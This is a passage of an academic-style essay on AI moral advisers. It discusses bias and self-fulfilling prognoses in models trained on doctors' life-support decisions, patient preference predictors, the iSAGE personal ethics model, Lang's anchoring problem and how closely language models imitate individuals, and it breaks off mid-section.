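This circularity is serious but perhaps not fatal. People can often recognise an admirable doctor before they can say what makes her admirable, and teaching hospitals rely on this. A more careful solution would follow Rawls, who identified competent judges by traits such as intelligence, knowledge and sympathy, not by their verdicts. A hospital could likewise look for doctors who listen to families, check the facts and admit mistakes. That is still a moral standard, but people can accept it without first agreeing about life support. It helps only if the doctors who meet it reach similar verdicts.

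A personal adviser uses Dr Maas's own record as the standard for her decisions because it is hers, and nobody has selected her as an exemplar or asked whether she is one.

### What a record contains besides moral judgement

Even an exemplary doctor's records would reflect other influences besides her moral judgement. Imagine five of Dr Maas's cases. She stopped one patient's treatment a day early because the unit had no free bed. She stopped another's because the law required her to respect a written refusal, though she thought the refusal unwise. In the third case, she gave way to the family's wish to stop. In the fourth, she followed the unit's custom of stopping after a month without progress. In the fifth, she waited three days longer than she thought right because another family had just complained about her. All five entries read "treatment withdrawn", with little or nothing about why.

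As in the earlier example of drug use and liver disease, a regression will attribute the effects of these pressures to features recorded on the form. If beds run short in winter, when patients are frailer, the adviser will give frailty too much weight in July, when half the beds are empty.

*The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians' Decisions* reports interviews with ten nurses and eight senior doctors in three American hospital systems in 2024. The paper names hospital policy, local culture, state law and medical societies' guidelines as likely reasons why American hospitals differ. The interviewees valued their hospitals' policies for legal protection and ethical guidance, but few knew them well. A doctor who doesn't know the policies well could easily mistake local custom for a rule.

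The label on a decision can also mislead. According to *Treatment-Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care*, researchers often report withholding a treatment and withdrawing it as one category. In the Danish unit it describes, doctors withheld treatment from 50 of 694 patients and withdrew it from 124. A model trained on the combined category could not distinguish a doctor who declines to start dialysis from one who switches off a ventilator.

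### How much depends on the doctor and the hospital

*Influence of health insurance on withdrawal of life sustaining treatment* compared similar American adults with severe brain injuries at different trauma centres to estimate how much the place of treatment matters. It found a median odds ratio of 1.49. This is the middle value obtained by taking many random pairs of centres and, for the same kind of patient, dividing the higher odds of withdrawal by the lower. If a patient has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawal at one centre, the chance is 27 per cent at a centre where the odds are 1.49 times as high.

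For spinal cord injuries in the neck, *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-supporting treatment in cervical spinal cord injury* gives almost the same ratio, 1.48. Recorded patient and hospital characteristics explained only 6 per cent of the variation between hospitals. The other 94 per cent may include differences in how ill the patients were, as well as custom and conviction, so it would be wrong to call all of it arbitrary.

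*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, found that practice also varied with individual doctors' beliefs, specialty and experience. In one survey it covers, doctors who had worked in rehabilitation expected better outcomes and more often chose to continue treatment, perhaps because they had seen what patients can regain months later. Two doctors with the same values can therefore make opposite choices if their forecasts differ. A model fitted only to their choices cannot separate a doctor's values from her forecasts, so an adviser built on it may present an outdated forecast as a moral commitment.

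Practice also changes over a career. Chapalain, Huet and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults*, followed 45,684 patients with brain injuries in 235 intensive care units in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 2009 and 2024, the share for whom doctors decided to withdraw life support rose from 7.5 to 19.7 per cent. Patients were older by the end, but the rise remained after adjustment for age and severity, and patients with sepsis or other injuries showed no similar trend. A model trained on one doctor's files from the whole period would average two quite different norms, and the figures don't show which was better.

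Some of the differences follow patient characteristics that should not affect the decision. In the American study of brain injuries, patients with no insurance or only public insurance were more likely than privately insured patients to have life support withdrawn within 72 hours, and less likely to go on to rehabilitation. Prejudice is one possible explanation, but families may also fear the bills, and the study may not have fully adjusted for differences in health. A model trained on these decisions would learn the pattern whatever its cause.

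Hospitals may not have the data to check for racial bias. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) left race out of a study of 2,391 patients because the electronic records did not identify it reliably. A model trained on such records could still absorb a racial bias through insurance or diagnosis, and nobody could use the same records to detect it. The records did include sex, and about 60 per cent of the women and 59 per cent of the men died after withdrawal of treatment, from organ failure or from another cardiac arrest. These figures are not adjusted for how ill the patients were.

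Bias in pain relief could be harder to find even where the records include race and sex. If a doctor takes women's reports of pain less seriously, she may write down a lower pain score as well as prescribing a lower dose. The dose will then look right for the recorded score.

### How withdrawal makes a prediction come true

Suppose Dr Maas withdraws treatment from 100 comatose patients because she believes that none of them can recover. All 100 die. Her files would look the same even if ten of the patients would have recovered with more time. If she continues treatment and the patient dies, she can learn that she was too hopeful, but stopping treatment removes the evidence that would show she was too pessimistic. A model trained on these outcomes will predict that the next such patient will die too. We therefore can't use her record to score her accuracy as Goldberg scored his psychologists,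 whose ratings did not affect the diagnoses.

Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate what is missing from such records. They studied 2,391 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital, and 340 were brain-dead or left hospital still unresponsive. The remaining 1,431 died before anyone could learn whether they might have woken: 867 after doctors withdrew treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome, and 564 from organ failure or another arrest. Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these cases in groups of three or four, with the original brain scans. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

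Every expert put the chance below 1 per cent for 36 per cent of the patients, and at 1 per cent or more for another 16 per cent. For the remaining 48 per cent, some experts put it below 1 per cent and others did not. Most of the estimates were small. At least one expert put the chance at 10 per cent or more for 203 patients, but all the experts did so for only 18.

The experts also reassessed 34 cases at least a year later and usually gave the same answer or one close to it. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be between people who are each consistent, so an adviser that made each of them more consistent would not resolve it. The experts gave high estimates to 30 disguised cases of patients who had recovered, so they could recognise good prospects. But nobody can check their estimates for the patients who died. The experts knew that those patients had died, and had trained in hospitals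 with the same gap in feedback.

Withdrawal can still be right when recovery is possible, as Elmer and colleagues stress, because a patient may not have wanted the life that recovery would bring. But the family may be relying on a forecast that looks more certain than it is because treatment was withdrawn from earlier patients. Doctors also sometimes limit treatment before the forecast is clear. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes one group of patients in which doctors did so early for about a third of those with an indeterminate prognosis.

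Statistics alone cannot correct the record. If Elmer and colleagues had counted all 1,431 uncertain cases as possible recoveries, the share of good outcomes would have risen from 26 to 86 per cent, a range too wide to guide decisions. Waiting longer before withdrawing treatment would give better information, but would mean more days of intensive treatment for patients who will not recover.

### Whose record has authority over a patient's care?

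If Dr Maas's new patient had written that he would never accept life with severe disability, she would have a strong reason to stop treatment even if she thought him mistaken. While he was competent, he had the right to make even unwise decisions about his own body. Doctors and relatives use a standard called substituted judgement to try to extend this right to patients who can no longer decide. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that the right decision matches that choice.

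No such moral claim applies to a doctor's record, because knowing what Dr Maas would choose does not oblige anyone to do it to somebody else. If a patient has always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, respect for him is a reason to withhold blood when he is unconscious. But a doctor of the same faith who withheld blood from everyone would wrong her other patients, however consistent she was. Her convictions might excuse her from taking part in a procedure, but they don't determine what the patient should receive.

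A patient's record can guide that patient's care even if the patient judged badly, but a clinician's record can guide other people's care only if there is independent reason to think that she judged well.

### Predicting what the patient would want

A different kind of personal model is based on the patient's authority. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Relatives often have to guess in such cases. Research cited in the paper found that when the better treatment is medically unclear, relatives identify the patient's wishes only slightly more often than they would by chance.

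Annette Rid and David Wendler had earlier proposed a patient preference predictor that would use survey data to estimate what people of the same age, sex and background would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, health records, questionnaire answers or choice experiment results. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide, and how strong those preferences are.

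The proposal drew many critical replies, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. Some critics argue that respecting a person requires understanding their reasons, and that a language model can't do this. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a grandfather wanted treatment even if nobody knows why. Other critics object that people present an edited self on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that patients can exclude such data and that people also edit themselves when they write living wills. Others fear that a family will find it hard to go against a numerical prediction. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and keep relatives and clinicians responsible for the decision.

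They concede that if a patient with a morbid fear of needles refuses a treatment that fits everything else she values, the predictor should follow her deeper values rather than her refusal. This makes the predictor harder to test, because researchers test predictors against the choices people make and have no comparable record of their deeper values. A predictor could therefore score well by reproducing the fear.

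Marchegiani (2026) presents a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's emails contain evidence about the decision, the family and doctors should read it in context, with its date and recipient. If the emails contain none, the model will rely on patterns from other people while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search for the patient's own statements and show them word for word.

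This is a strong argument against fine-tuning on old messages, but a weaker one against choice experiments. A patient's answers to 60 invented cases might not cover her current situation, and a relative who read them all would struggle to combine them. A fitted model can combine them, using only her choices.

The first working prototype came from critics of the proposal. Starke and Jox had doubted that a language model could apply a patient's own reasoning. With colleagues, they then tested simpler machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), using survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data that health records would probably contain, and a third added personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the respondents' partners,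 with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. The study covered one yes-or-no survey question, not decisions about unconscious patients. Earp and colleagues had not finished their own language-model prototype when they replied to their critics in April 2026.

For the man on the ventilator, a predictor of this kind would use his letters and his daughter's account of him, but not Dr Maas's files.

### A clinician's record as a mirror

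A defender of the personal adviser can give up the claim to authority and still find a use for the record. Dr Maas is responsible for her own conduct, and her files may show her something about it that she would want to change. The model could show her, for example, that she tends to stop sooner for drug users, without recommending anything. She would then have to find out why herself.

Checking for bias is the best use of a clinician's record, though a single doctor's files will seldom prove it. Suppose a doctor's files contain 300 decisions about whether to withdraw treatment, 30 of them about drug users. She withdrew it from 18 of those 30 (60 per cent) and from 122 of the other 270 (45 per cent). The gap is 15 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 points in the opposite direction to 33 points. Even a clear gap could arise because the drug users were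 sicker. She could test for bias further by judging pairs of invented patients who differ only in drug use, mixed in with many others so that she doesn't notice the test.

The mirror also can't show mistakes that her decisions concealed. To look for these, she could use Elmer and colleagues' method and ask doctors elsewhere to review some of her withdrawals, mixed with disguised cases of patients who recovered. Seeing a pattern may not be enough to change it. Elmer and colleagues cite research in which warning people about bias did not work. Requiring a second doctor to review every early withdrawal might help more than showing her a chart.

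### Ethicists, guidelines and committees

A designer who doesn't want to treat clinicians' conduct as the standard could use ethicists' judgements instead. METHAD, which Meier and colleagues presented in 2022, is the best-known attempt at a general adviser for clinical ethics. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a proof of concept that combines machine learning with a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each factor raises or lowers others by a weighted amount. The user enters the patient's condition and preferences, and the system rates a treatment from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

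METHAD covers respect for autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, but leaves out justice, the fourth standard principle of medical ethics. It therefore has no principle that would count against withdrawing life support sooner from uninsured patients. If such a system used cases labelled by ethicists, bed shortages and fear of complaints would not influence the labels, and the ethicists could publish their reasons. But someone would still have to choose the ethicists, and combining their judgements into a single number would hide their disagreements, as it does with doctors.

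A profession can debate its guidance in public and revise it, but the guidance is general and clinicians may not follow it. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients who die after a cardiac arrest do so before anyone can reliably estimate their outcome, and without the tests that guidelines recommend. An ethics committee can hear the family, ask about the bed shortage and discover that a doctor is following custom. But it is slower, and there is no agreed way to measure how well such committees work.

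The academic debate about AI in this role has covered a fairly narrow range of subjects. Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues collected the reasons for and against it from 44 papers, found mostly by searches in September 2022. Twenty of the papers were commentaries and only one reported empirical research. Autonomy dominated the reasons on both sides. Better predictions might give patients the treatment they want, but they might also reduce patients to statistics. Most of the reasons concerning justice were warnings that AI would repeat existing biases. Few papers discussed whether users could understand the output. The review did not grade the quality of the arguments, so it does not show which side has the better case.

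Doctors were wary in a later survey. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) asked 200 anaesthetists and 200 specialists in internal medicine in Germany about a program that would predict an incapacitated patient's wishes. In their written answers, 122 hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objectivity or less bias, but 146 feared that the program would dehumanise decisions, 55 that doctors would rely on it too much, and 46 that it would be wrong. More than 70 per cent fully agreed that they would want to be able to follow how it reached its predictions.

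The doctors viewed human ethics services more favourably. Four-fifths had access to one, and 92 per cent of the rest wanted it. One doctor valued case reviews because they make the team and the relatives pause and ask whether what they are doing is good. The doctors had signed up online, and they judged the program from a description without having used it. The program modelled the patient, and they may feel differently about a model of themselves.

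### Who answers for a decision that followed the adviser?

If Dr Maas withdraws treatment after the screen shows 73 per cent, she remains answerable for the decision. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, argue that responsibility requires an agent who understands moral norms, acts consciously and can respond to a suffering person. They conclude that no AI system meets these conditions, so a clinician cannot hand responsibility to one. A reader can accept this practical conclusion without settling the claim about consciousness, since a program has made no promise to the patient and cannot be struck off the medical register.

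A doctor can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if she was free and able to make it differently. Omeljančiuk and colleagues therefore want clinicians to keep the authority to overrule the system, to face no pressure to follow it, and to be able to trace and explain its outputs. They also want patients to know when AI has played a part. Under that rule, Dr Maas would have to tell the daughter that she had consulted a model of her own past decisions. The daughter could then ask what those decisions have to do with her father, and Dr Maas would need an answer that refers to his prospects and wishes.

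A clinician is no less responsible for a decision when the system agrees with her. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors using clinical AI wrongly accept the system's confirmation of their first opinion in 5 to 30 per cent of decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the system are. A personal adviser gives even less independent support than clinical AI in general, because its makers built it to agree with its user, and it will share many of her mistakes.

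Other people can share the blame. Developers are responsible for a model that gives a confident figure for a patient unlike any in the record, and a hospital is responsible for a rota that leaves its doctors no time to question the model's output. Hindocha and Badea argue that everyone who designs, builds and uses such a system should share responsibility, and they note that legal liability may fall on someone who is not morally at fault. Shared responsibility can leave a family with nobody who will explain the decision, so a hospital should name one person to do so before anyone uses the adviser, and for a decision about life support that should be the doctor who made it.

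## The proposal for a language model of one's own ethics

Dr Maas's hospital files cover one part of her life, and bed shortages and hospital custom shaped much of what they contain. Giubilini and colleagues proposed a language model, iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics"), that would learn from a much wider record.

### What iSAGE would learn and do

The user would choose the training material, which could include reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas and recordings of speech. It could also include behaviour, since shopping sites already infer people's tastes from their clicks. The user could keep iSAGE up to date by connecting it to her email, calendar, bank data and fitness tracker. To protect this material, Giubilini and colleagues suggest running a small model on the user's own computer,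 or a dedicated one in a secure facility.

If the user asked about a decision, iSAGE would describe the kind of person her past choices suggest she is, list the values she seems to put first, and predict which option she would choose. It would also state its confidence and the weight it had given to each factor. The user could reject the description, but she would first have to think about whether it fitted her.

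Giubilini and colleagues claim two main benefits. One is self-knowledge, because people remember their past choices in flattering ways and a dated record can correct those memories. The other is self-creation, or working out what kind of person to become and moving towards it. The system might forecast how a major life event would change the user's priorities, an idea they call highly speculative. It might also draw on a model of somebody the user admires, such as the philosopher Peter Singer.

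They described their contribution as "theoretical only", and nobody appears to have built iSAGE since. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, still list it among academic proposals, separately from commercial products. iSAGE's inventors call it a "digital twin", but Annoni and colleagues object to using that term for such systems. In engineering, a digital twin is a model of a machine that sensors keep up to date, and engineers can measure how closely the two match. A language model of a person has no comparable measure, so the name may lead users to trust it too much.

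Some of the parts exist in systems that are not ethical advisers. *AI and My Values* (2026) had a language model infer people's values from casual chats and answer questions as those people would. According to Fast Company Middle East, a commercial product, Sentience, builds a personal copy of a user from as much of their digital life as they allow.

### The argument for iSAGE

The case for building it has five steps:

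1. People's values show partly in their choices, and their choices partly form those values.
2. An observer can therefore infer someone's values from a record of their choices, and may notice things that introspection misses.
3. A language model trained on the record can make these inferences.
4. If the model keeps updating, it can follow values that change.
5. People who know their values, and know how those values are changing, are better able to live by them or revise them.

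For the claim about choices, Giubilini and colleagues draw on Aristotle, who thought people become just by doing just things, and on Sartre, who thought people make themselves through their choices. Their own, more moderate view is that a fairly stable self guides a person's choices over months or a few years, and that those choices reshape it over longer periods. This is plausible, but not everything someone does can reveal what she values, because then nobody could ever act against her values, and iSAGE is meant partly to point out when the user does so. The evidence of her values must therefore also include other things, such as what she says and what she regrets, and someone has to decide how much each kind of evidence counts.

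Their example of a user called Alex shows how hard that decision is. Alex cares about family and loyalty, phones her parents every week and visits them every holiday. Then she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting less often, and suggests video calls before her trips. It also tells her that career and success have become more important to her relative to family over the past year. The suggestion and the report imply different explanations for the missed visits. Her values may have changed, in which case she isn't falling short of them by visiting less, or she may value family as much as ever and be failing to act on it. She may also have taken the job to pay for her parents' care, in which case neither explanation is true.

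Observers can notice things about a person that the person misses, as close friends often do. But they first notice a pattern of behaviour, which could come from a value, a habit or weakness of will. A man who eats meat every day may think it is right, may never have thought about it, or may resolve every night to stop. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know how he feels afterwards, whether he has tried to change, and what he does when meat isn't in front of him. A friend may know some of this, and the man's own letters might show it, but his shopping history won't. An inference from conduct to values is therefore weak unless the record also includes the person's reactions to their own conduct.

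Giubilini and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer preferences, including a study in which models were right in over 80 per cent of the cases about which they were most confident. They acknowledge that nobody had tested this ability for personal moral guidance. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that language-model copies of people capture some differences between them but not yet the unique judgements of particular individuals. Some people may also not have a single outlook to copy. Some participants in *AI and My Values* gave high ratings both to the persona modelled on them and to one designed as its opposite, because each matched a different side of their outlook.

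The promise to show the weight of each factor is also hard to keep. A Bradley–Terry model has weights that anyone can read, but a language model asked for its reasons generates a plausible explanation that may not match the process that produced its answer.

Self-knowledge doesn't always help people live by their values. Giubilini and colleagues imagine an environmentalist who learns from iSAGE how far she falls short of her values and gives up on the cause. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that people may be able to keep high standards partly because they are free to fall short of them. If an adviser pointed out every failure, its user might lower her standards to match her behaviour.

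Updating the model is technically the easy part. The adviser also has to decide which changes in the user to follow.

### The Anchoring Problem

The Anchoring Problem, as Lang (2025) calls it in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, is the choice between an adviser that holds to the values the user began with ("dropping anchor") and one that follows whatever values she now has or aspires to ("chasing the horizon"). An adviser that always holds to the original values will treat moral growth as backsliding, while one that always follows the user's current or hoped-for values will approve every excuse.

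Lang's adviser would use questionnaires, interviews and behavioural data to build two internal models, one of the user as she is and one of the person she wants to be. It would give advice meant to narrow the gap between them. The second model is less reliable, because people's ideals for themselves are often incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and they change. Both models must therefore be open to revision. The second should also include how the user wants to reach her ideal, since someone who hopes to lose 20 pounds by Christmas may not want to lose them in a month.

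In Lang's example, a lapsed vegetarian is staying with a generous host who offers a dish of meat. Suppose the guest is Dr Maas, who gave up meat six years ago because of how farms treat animals and told her adviser that she wanted to keep to it. Since last winter she has eaten meat about once a week. Her hosts have now cooked lamb in her honour, and she asks the adviser what to do. It replies that the person she wants to be would thank them warmly and decline, and she answers that she isn't that person.

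There are three possible explanations:

- The models are wrong. Perhaps she avoided meat mainly because her partner did, and the adviser mistook this for a principle. It should correct its models.
- Her values have changed. She used to think that eating meat was wrong and no longer does. The adviser should update its models.
- She still thinks it is wrong, but she is tempted and is disowning the value to excuse herself, perhaps without realising it. The adviser should keep its models and say why it doubts her.

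If she says "I never believed that", it suggests the model is faulty, while "I no longer believe that" suggests she has changed her mind. But someone making excuses could say either.

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user work out together what has happened. The adviser contributes patterns from the user's past, and the user contributes what she knows from living her life. Each can ask the other for reasons. A sudden, large and unexplained change of values needs more support than a small one with an obvious cause. The adviser can leave its models unchanged until the user gives a good reason to revise them, but it can't stop her from acting as she chooses.

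Lang uses a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard to decide what to ask. Some values conflict only because of circumstances, as when a visitor with one day in a town must choose between a hike and a concert. Others conflict directly, because seeing things in one way excludes seeing them in the other. Lang thinks weakness of will arises only in direct conflicts. Dr Maas could be in either kind of conflict. Kindness to a host and concern for animals conflict only because of the circumstances of this meal, but seeing the lamb as a treat conflicts directly with seeing it as an animal somebody wronged.

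The adviser could therefore ask whether she would eat the same dish in a restaurant. If she says no, and explains that she can't bear to refuse people who have spent a day cooking for her, her ideal probably has an exception that the model lacks. O'Neill and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Flora visits her grandmother, who has grilled a chicken for her. Their adviser reminds Flora to consider the cook's feelings, because she has regretted ignoring them before. Its advice may thus depend on which of the user's regrets it has recorded.

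If Dr Maas says instead that vegetarianism now seems too demanding, the adviser would ask what she felt after the meals last winter and whether she has kept other commitments that seemed too demanding. Lang suggests that guilt, or a sense of having betrayed herself, points to weakness of will, while a feeling that the old ideal is foreign to her points to real change. If her answers don't settle the question, the adviser would leave both models unchanged until it has more evidence.

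Guilt is a poor guide, though. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he has accepted the morality of slaveholders. A person who has left a strict religion may feel guilty for years about things she no longer thinks wrong. Guilt shows that a value still affects someone, but she may no longer endorse it. Lang recommends that the adviser support the view the user has endorsed after deliberation, unless there is good reason to doubt it. This protects the user from passing temptations but puts new values at a disadvantage, because people often feel drawn to a value before they can argue for it.

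Lang says that a co-reasoning system must be "philosophy complete", meaning competent to discuss any area of philosophy. It needs definitions of weakness of will, self-ignorance and genuine change, and ways of recognising each in conversation. It must also explain its doubts truthfully. It can't be neutral about how values change, even if it adopts each user's own theory of how they do. If a user persuaded it that its rules for accepting changes were wrong, it would still have used those rules to accept the revision.

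Language models can already discuss weakness of will competently, but telling an excuse from a conviction is much harder. Even people who have been married for decades get it wrong. The method also needs a user with time, honesty and some self-insight, and Lang leaves advisers for people with little self-insight to future work. His proposal is theoretical, so there is no evidence yet that co-reasoning would reliably separate the three explanations.

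The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised model tries to predict what the user must decide. Lang answers that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user. This answer works only if she treats the prediction as one consideration among others. Giubilini and colleagues believe that people partly make their values by choosing. If they are right, her earlier choices can't determine what she should choose when the choice will change what she values.

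### Should an adviser inspire or command?

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish two ways of learning from someone. A friend can tell you that it is raining, in which case you rely on the friend, or point at the window so that you see for yourself. Similarly, an "authority machine" gives moral advice for users to accept, while an "inspiration machine" prompts them to work out the answer themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that moral advisers should be inspiration machines.

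They share the worry of O'Neill and colleagues that a user who merely accepts a verdict will be no better prepared for the next case. They add that she leaves other members of her community to catch the authority's mistakes, and that she loses practice in moral judgement, as drivers who always follow a navigation app fail to learn the roads.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai class iSAGE as an inspiration machine because it is meant to prompt reflection. Voinea also co-wrote the iSAGE paper. The classification seems generous, because iSAGE typically names the option the user would probably choose, and users could easily take that as an instruction. The three also warn that an adviser loaded with the user's own values encourages the user to defer to it, because people tend to think their values are better than other people's and may feel that they did the moral work when they set it up. A model trained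 on someone's own letters could have the same effect.

Giving reasons may not prevent this. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which advice influenced people's judgements whether or not it came with an argument. A better safeguard might be to hide the prediction until the user has recorded her own view and her reasons for it.

Another objection is that a personal adviser shows people only their own views. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports Leuenberger's argument that personalised advisers narrow their users' moral development by extrapolating cautiously from what those users already believe. Leuenberger prefers a general adviser that presents competing views. Lang thinks an adviser built on a fixed theory is worse for moral development, because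 its advice will always follow the same theory. Few people would choose such an adviser unless they already agreed with it. But this reply doesn't apply to a general adviser that presents several theories.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype, CONSIDER, that works in the opposite way to iSAGE. Its language model argues against the user on divisive moral topics, but the aim is not to move users towards the middle. The researchers follow John Stuart Mill, who held that an opponent may be right, partly right, or wrong in a way that helps people understand their own position. A personal adviser might show Dr Maas that she has always given great weight to age, but it would not be designed to present the best case against doing so. A tool like CONSIDER could complement it by presenting that case.

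### Moral data and outside influence

A model of someone's ethics would be valuable to other people. O'Neill and colleagues imagine a landlord who wants to know whether a tenant respects property, a person who suspects that their fiancée thinks occasional cheating is acceptable, and parents checking a babysitter. Employers, divorce lawyers, police and blackmailers might want it too. People also tolerate moral disagreements less than other disagreements, so a leak could end friendships. Patterns among users could even let others guess the views of people who had never used such a system.

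The iSAGE proposal would address this through consent, local storage and the user's control over the training material. These measures would help, but local storage doesn't protect the model from a thief, a jealous partner or a court order. Commercial products may not use local storage at all. Sentience, for example, runs mainly on Claude, which operates on remote servers.

The user's consent also doesn't cover the other people in her record. Alex's emails contain her parents' words. Dr Maas's most informative decisions are in confidential patient files, and she has no right to train a private adviser on them.

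Control over the material has another drawback. If Dr Maas leaves out the messages she is ashamed of, the adviser will describe the person she would like others to see, and it will miss some of the gaps between her ideals and her conduct that it was meant to reveal. But including those messages would make the record more dangerous to keep.

Even with perfect privacy, other people would influence the advice. O'Neill and colleagues point out that no adviser can be fully personal, because designers choose how it presents options, and the order of the options can affect a decision. The company providing the adviser may also have its own interests. A user has little chance of checking whether a recommendation came from her values or someone else's, since she would already need to know what her values imply.

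Lang accepts that an adviser could give the user a false belief about herself, which she then makes true by acting on it. He replies that friends, advertisers and politicians already influence people, and that a personal adviser at least works with the user's consent and from her own commitments. He recommends plain, factual text unless she asks for something more forceful, and argues that many separate advisers are safer than a single central one. But advertisers, unlike a personal adviser, don't claim to speak for the people they try to persuade. And if most personal advisers run on the same few language models, they may push many users in the same direction.

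The worry about adequate reasons applies even when the advice is right. Suppose Flora ought to eat her grandmother's chicken and does so only because her adviser recommends it. O'Neill and colleagues cite the philosopher Philip Nickel, who holds that a person must recognise what morality requires, and why, to act morally. On that view, Flora's action may not be a moral one, because she hasn't noticed her grandmother's effort or the respect that accepting the meal would show.

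Giubilini and colleagues would answer that iSAGE explains its advice. However, its standard explanation is that Flora is the kind of person who puts family first. That is a fact about Flora, but her reason for eating the chicken should be about her grandmother. An adviser could avoid this fault by using the record of her past decisions to find considerations she has cared about, then pointing out the ones present in the kitchen.

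Explanations also can't help if the user's ideals are bad. Lang considers a sincere eugenicist who wants to live up to his beliefs. Designers could block the worst values, as the makers of chatbots do, and Lang hopes that constant questioning would weaken other bad values. But this hope depends on bad values surviving scrutiny less well than good ones. Lang's adviser is meant to tell the user what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, not what is right. Her wishes give that advice moral weight only if there is some independent reason to trust them.

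### Can moral advice come from a machine?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, doubts that anyone can separate moral advice from the person who gives it. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma. Zack will probably live another decade with a reduced quality of life if doctors do everything possible, but his organs could save three people if they stop. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps easily that night.

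Most readers will feel that something has gone wrong, although nothing would be wrong if Adam had used an app to calculate mortgage payments. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that anyone competent can do a sum for someone else, but a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, and any remorse will be about that person's own decision. Good advice also gets part of its force from the adviser's life. A sentence that is profound when spoken by someone who has faced such a choice can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow thinks machines have no moral authority because they have no such lives.

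Lang uses the first half of this argument to support personal advisers, because generic advice ignores whose dilemma it is. In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) goes further and rewrites the story so that Adam has a companion AI, Hal, which has observed him for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide and time is short. He reasons that he knows his father best and that Hal knows Adam best, so he accepts Hal's help while keeping responsibility for the decision. Gogoshin thinks this Adam deserves no criticism.

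This Adam seems less foolish than the original, and his case answers the complaint that the advice isn't personal, but it doesn't give Hal moral authority. Perhaps a personal adviser needs none, since a diary can remind someone of what matters to him even though it has no experience of life. Sparrow allows that books can help people frame a decision. But in that case Hal has no more authority than the record it learned from, which may contain no answer if Adam is truly torn. Adam could learn from Hal's prediction what he was likely to do, but he would still have to decide whether to do it.

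Gogoshin has Hal consider the values of the father, Zack, as well as Adam's. Zack's values should come first in a decision about his own treatment, for the same reason that a patient preference predictor uses the patient's record and not the doctor's. Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but in practice he often favored his own family. Anyone modelling Zack would have to decide whether his arguments or his actions showed his values.

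## How closely language models copy real individuals

Gogoshin stipulates that the fictional Hal can predict most of Adam's choices. Since 2022, researchers have been testing how well real language models copy particular people, mostly with surveys and personality questionnaires. Only a few of the tasks have involved moral choices.

### A copy of Daniel Dennett

In an early and well-known example, Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 language model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model for each question. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

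Guessing would identify Dennett's own answer 20 per cent of the time. Twenty-five experts on his work identified it 51 per cent of the time, and 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. Ninety-eight ordinary research participants did little better than chance. For two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

The experiment tested whether the answers sounded like Dennett, not whether they agreed with him. An answer that reached the opposite conclusion to his would have counted in the model's favour if it fooled the experts. Dr Maas would need to know whether a model of her reaches the same verdicts as she does.

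### A thousand interviews and normalised accuracy

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely a language model's answers matched those of the person it was copying. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, work, health and politics. The researchers gave GPT-4o each transcript and told it to answer as that person. The copies and the people then answered the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the people answered them again.

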